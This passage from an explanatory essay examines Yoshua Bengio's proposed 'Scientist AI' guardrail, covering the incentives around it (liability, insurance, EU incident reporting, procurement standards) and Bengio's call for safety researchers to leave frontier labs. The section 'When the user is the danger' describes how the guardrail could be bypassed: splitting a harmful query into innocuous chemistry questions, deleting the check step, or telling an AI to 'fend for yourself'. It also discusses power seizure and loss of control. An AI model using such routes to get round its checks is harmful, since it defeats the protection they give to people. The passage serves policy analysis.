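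|---|---|---|
| Saving from prevented incidents | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Extra computing | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Useful work lost | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Net result | $180,000 gain | $180,000 loss |

The guardrail prevents the same damage in both columns, and society as a whole is better off with it. But a company has no financial reason to buy it if others bear most of the damage. Bengio uses this argument to support liability law, which could make investment in safety profitable even in the short term.

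Insurers could have a similar effect. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. They could require an approved guardrail as a condition of cover, much as they require sprinklers in a warehouse. To set a price, they would need records of how often agents cause damage with and without the guardrail. Lu and Bengio want companies and countries to collect such evidence in a common form, because no single organisation sees enough failures and near misses to identify every new risk.

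The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model among the incidents the model's provider must report. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is voluntary. Reporting rules would produce some of the evidence insurers need, but they don't require anyone to install a guardrail.

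Governments could also require a guardrail when they buy AI systems. Butler (2026), in *The guardrail advantage*, reports that government legal departments say a lack of clear rules is holding up their use of AI, so a purchasing standard might be welcome. The standard should specify results, such as the share of harmful actions a guardrail must stop at a given rate of false alarms. If it only required "a guardrail", a company could install one and set the threshold so high that it never blocked anything. Requiring Scientist AI by name would favour a product that Canada and Germany are paying for, before anyone had shown that it worked.

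Bengio argues that proof of a safe and competitive method would make regulation easier, since it would remove the argument to governments that safety means falling behind. This seems right, but someone has to demonstrate the method first. He also thinks the companies lack attention more than money, because competition keeps them working on small changes to a method they know. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might have more reason to gamble on a different method. Bengio found this plausible, though neither gave an example.

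In October 2026, Bengio appealed directly to the companies' researchers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that safety work at those companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. He told readers who truly prioritise safety that "it is time for you to leave", and said LawZero had a plan to raise billions more. He acknowledged good reasons for staying, including access to information that outsiders lack.

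Bengio's appeal could help LawZero hire the engineers it needs. It could also make the guardrail harder to sell, because the employees he is asking to resign are the ones most likely to argue for an outside check. How much harder depends on how much influence those employees have now, and Bengio evidently thinks they have little.

### When the user is the danger

An honest predictor could also help criminals. Suppose a criminal has 500 possible recipes for a poison, only one of which works, and testing each takes a week. If the Predictor's estimates put the right one in the top five, the search takes at most five weeks instead of up to 500. Calibration makes the Predictor more useful to the criminal, because a model that was often confidently wrong would lead them to waste weeks testing the wrong recipes.

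The guardrail is supposed to refuse such questions, but a patient user could divide the problem into pieces that look like ordinary chemistry. Anyone who controls the software can also delete the check, which is step 3 of the planning loop, and the rest of the agent would still work. LawZero would therefore have to keep a powerful Predictor's weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network, away from people who might misuse them. That would limit how thoroughly outside researchers could inspect the Predictor.

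Bengio says his guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse. He told 80,000 Hours that someone could remove the guardrail or instruct an AI system to "fend for yourself". He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than people losing control of AI by accident, partly because he thinks he has found a way to prevent accidental loss of control.

Good advice may not change what people do, either. In the comments on Wiblin's summary, one reader imagined people asking a Scientist AI about a plan for making superintelligence safe and being told it had an 88.5% chance of ending in disaster. Another expected only a few careful people to ask and then stop. That reader thought many others would never ask, or would ask only how to build superintelligence, while a third group would go ahead despite the answer for fear that reckless people would build it first.

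Bengio proposes a treaty to address this. Its members would agree to develop advanced AI only by methods with strong safety assurances, not to use it to dominate other countries, and to share the benefits. Wiblin objected that ten or twenty governments could jointly oppress everyone else, or that one of them could take control of the group. Bengio said he would start with democracies and a clear agreement about the mission, but admitted that this came with no guarantee. Rival countries would also need ways to verify that the others were keeping their promises, and he said too few researchers were working on such methods.
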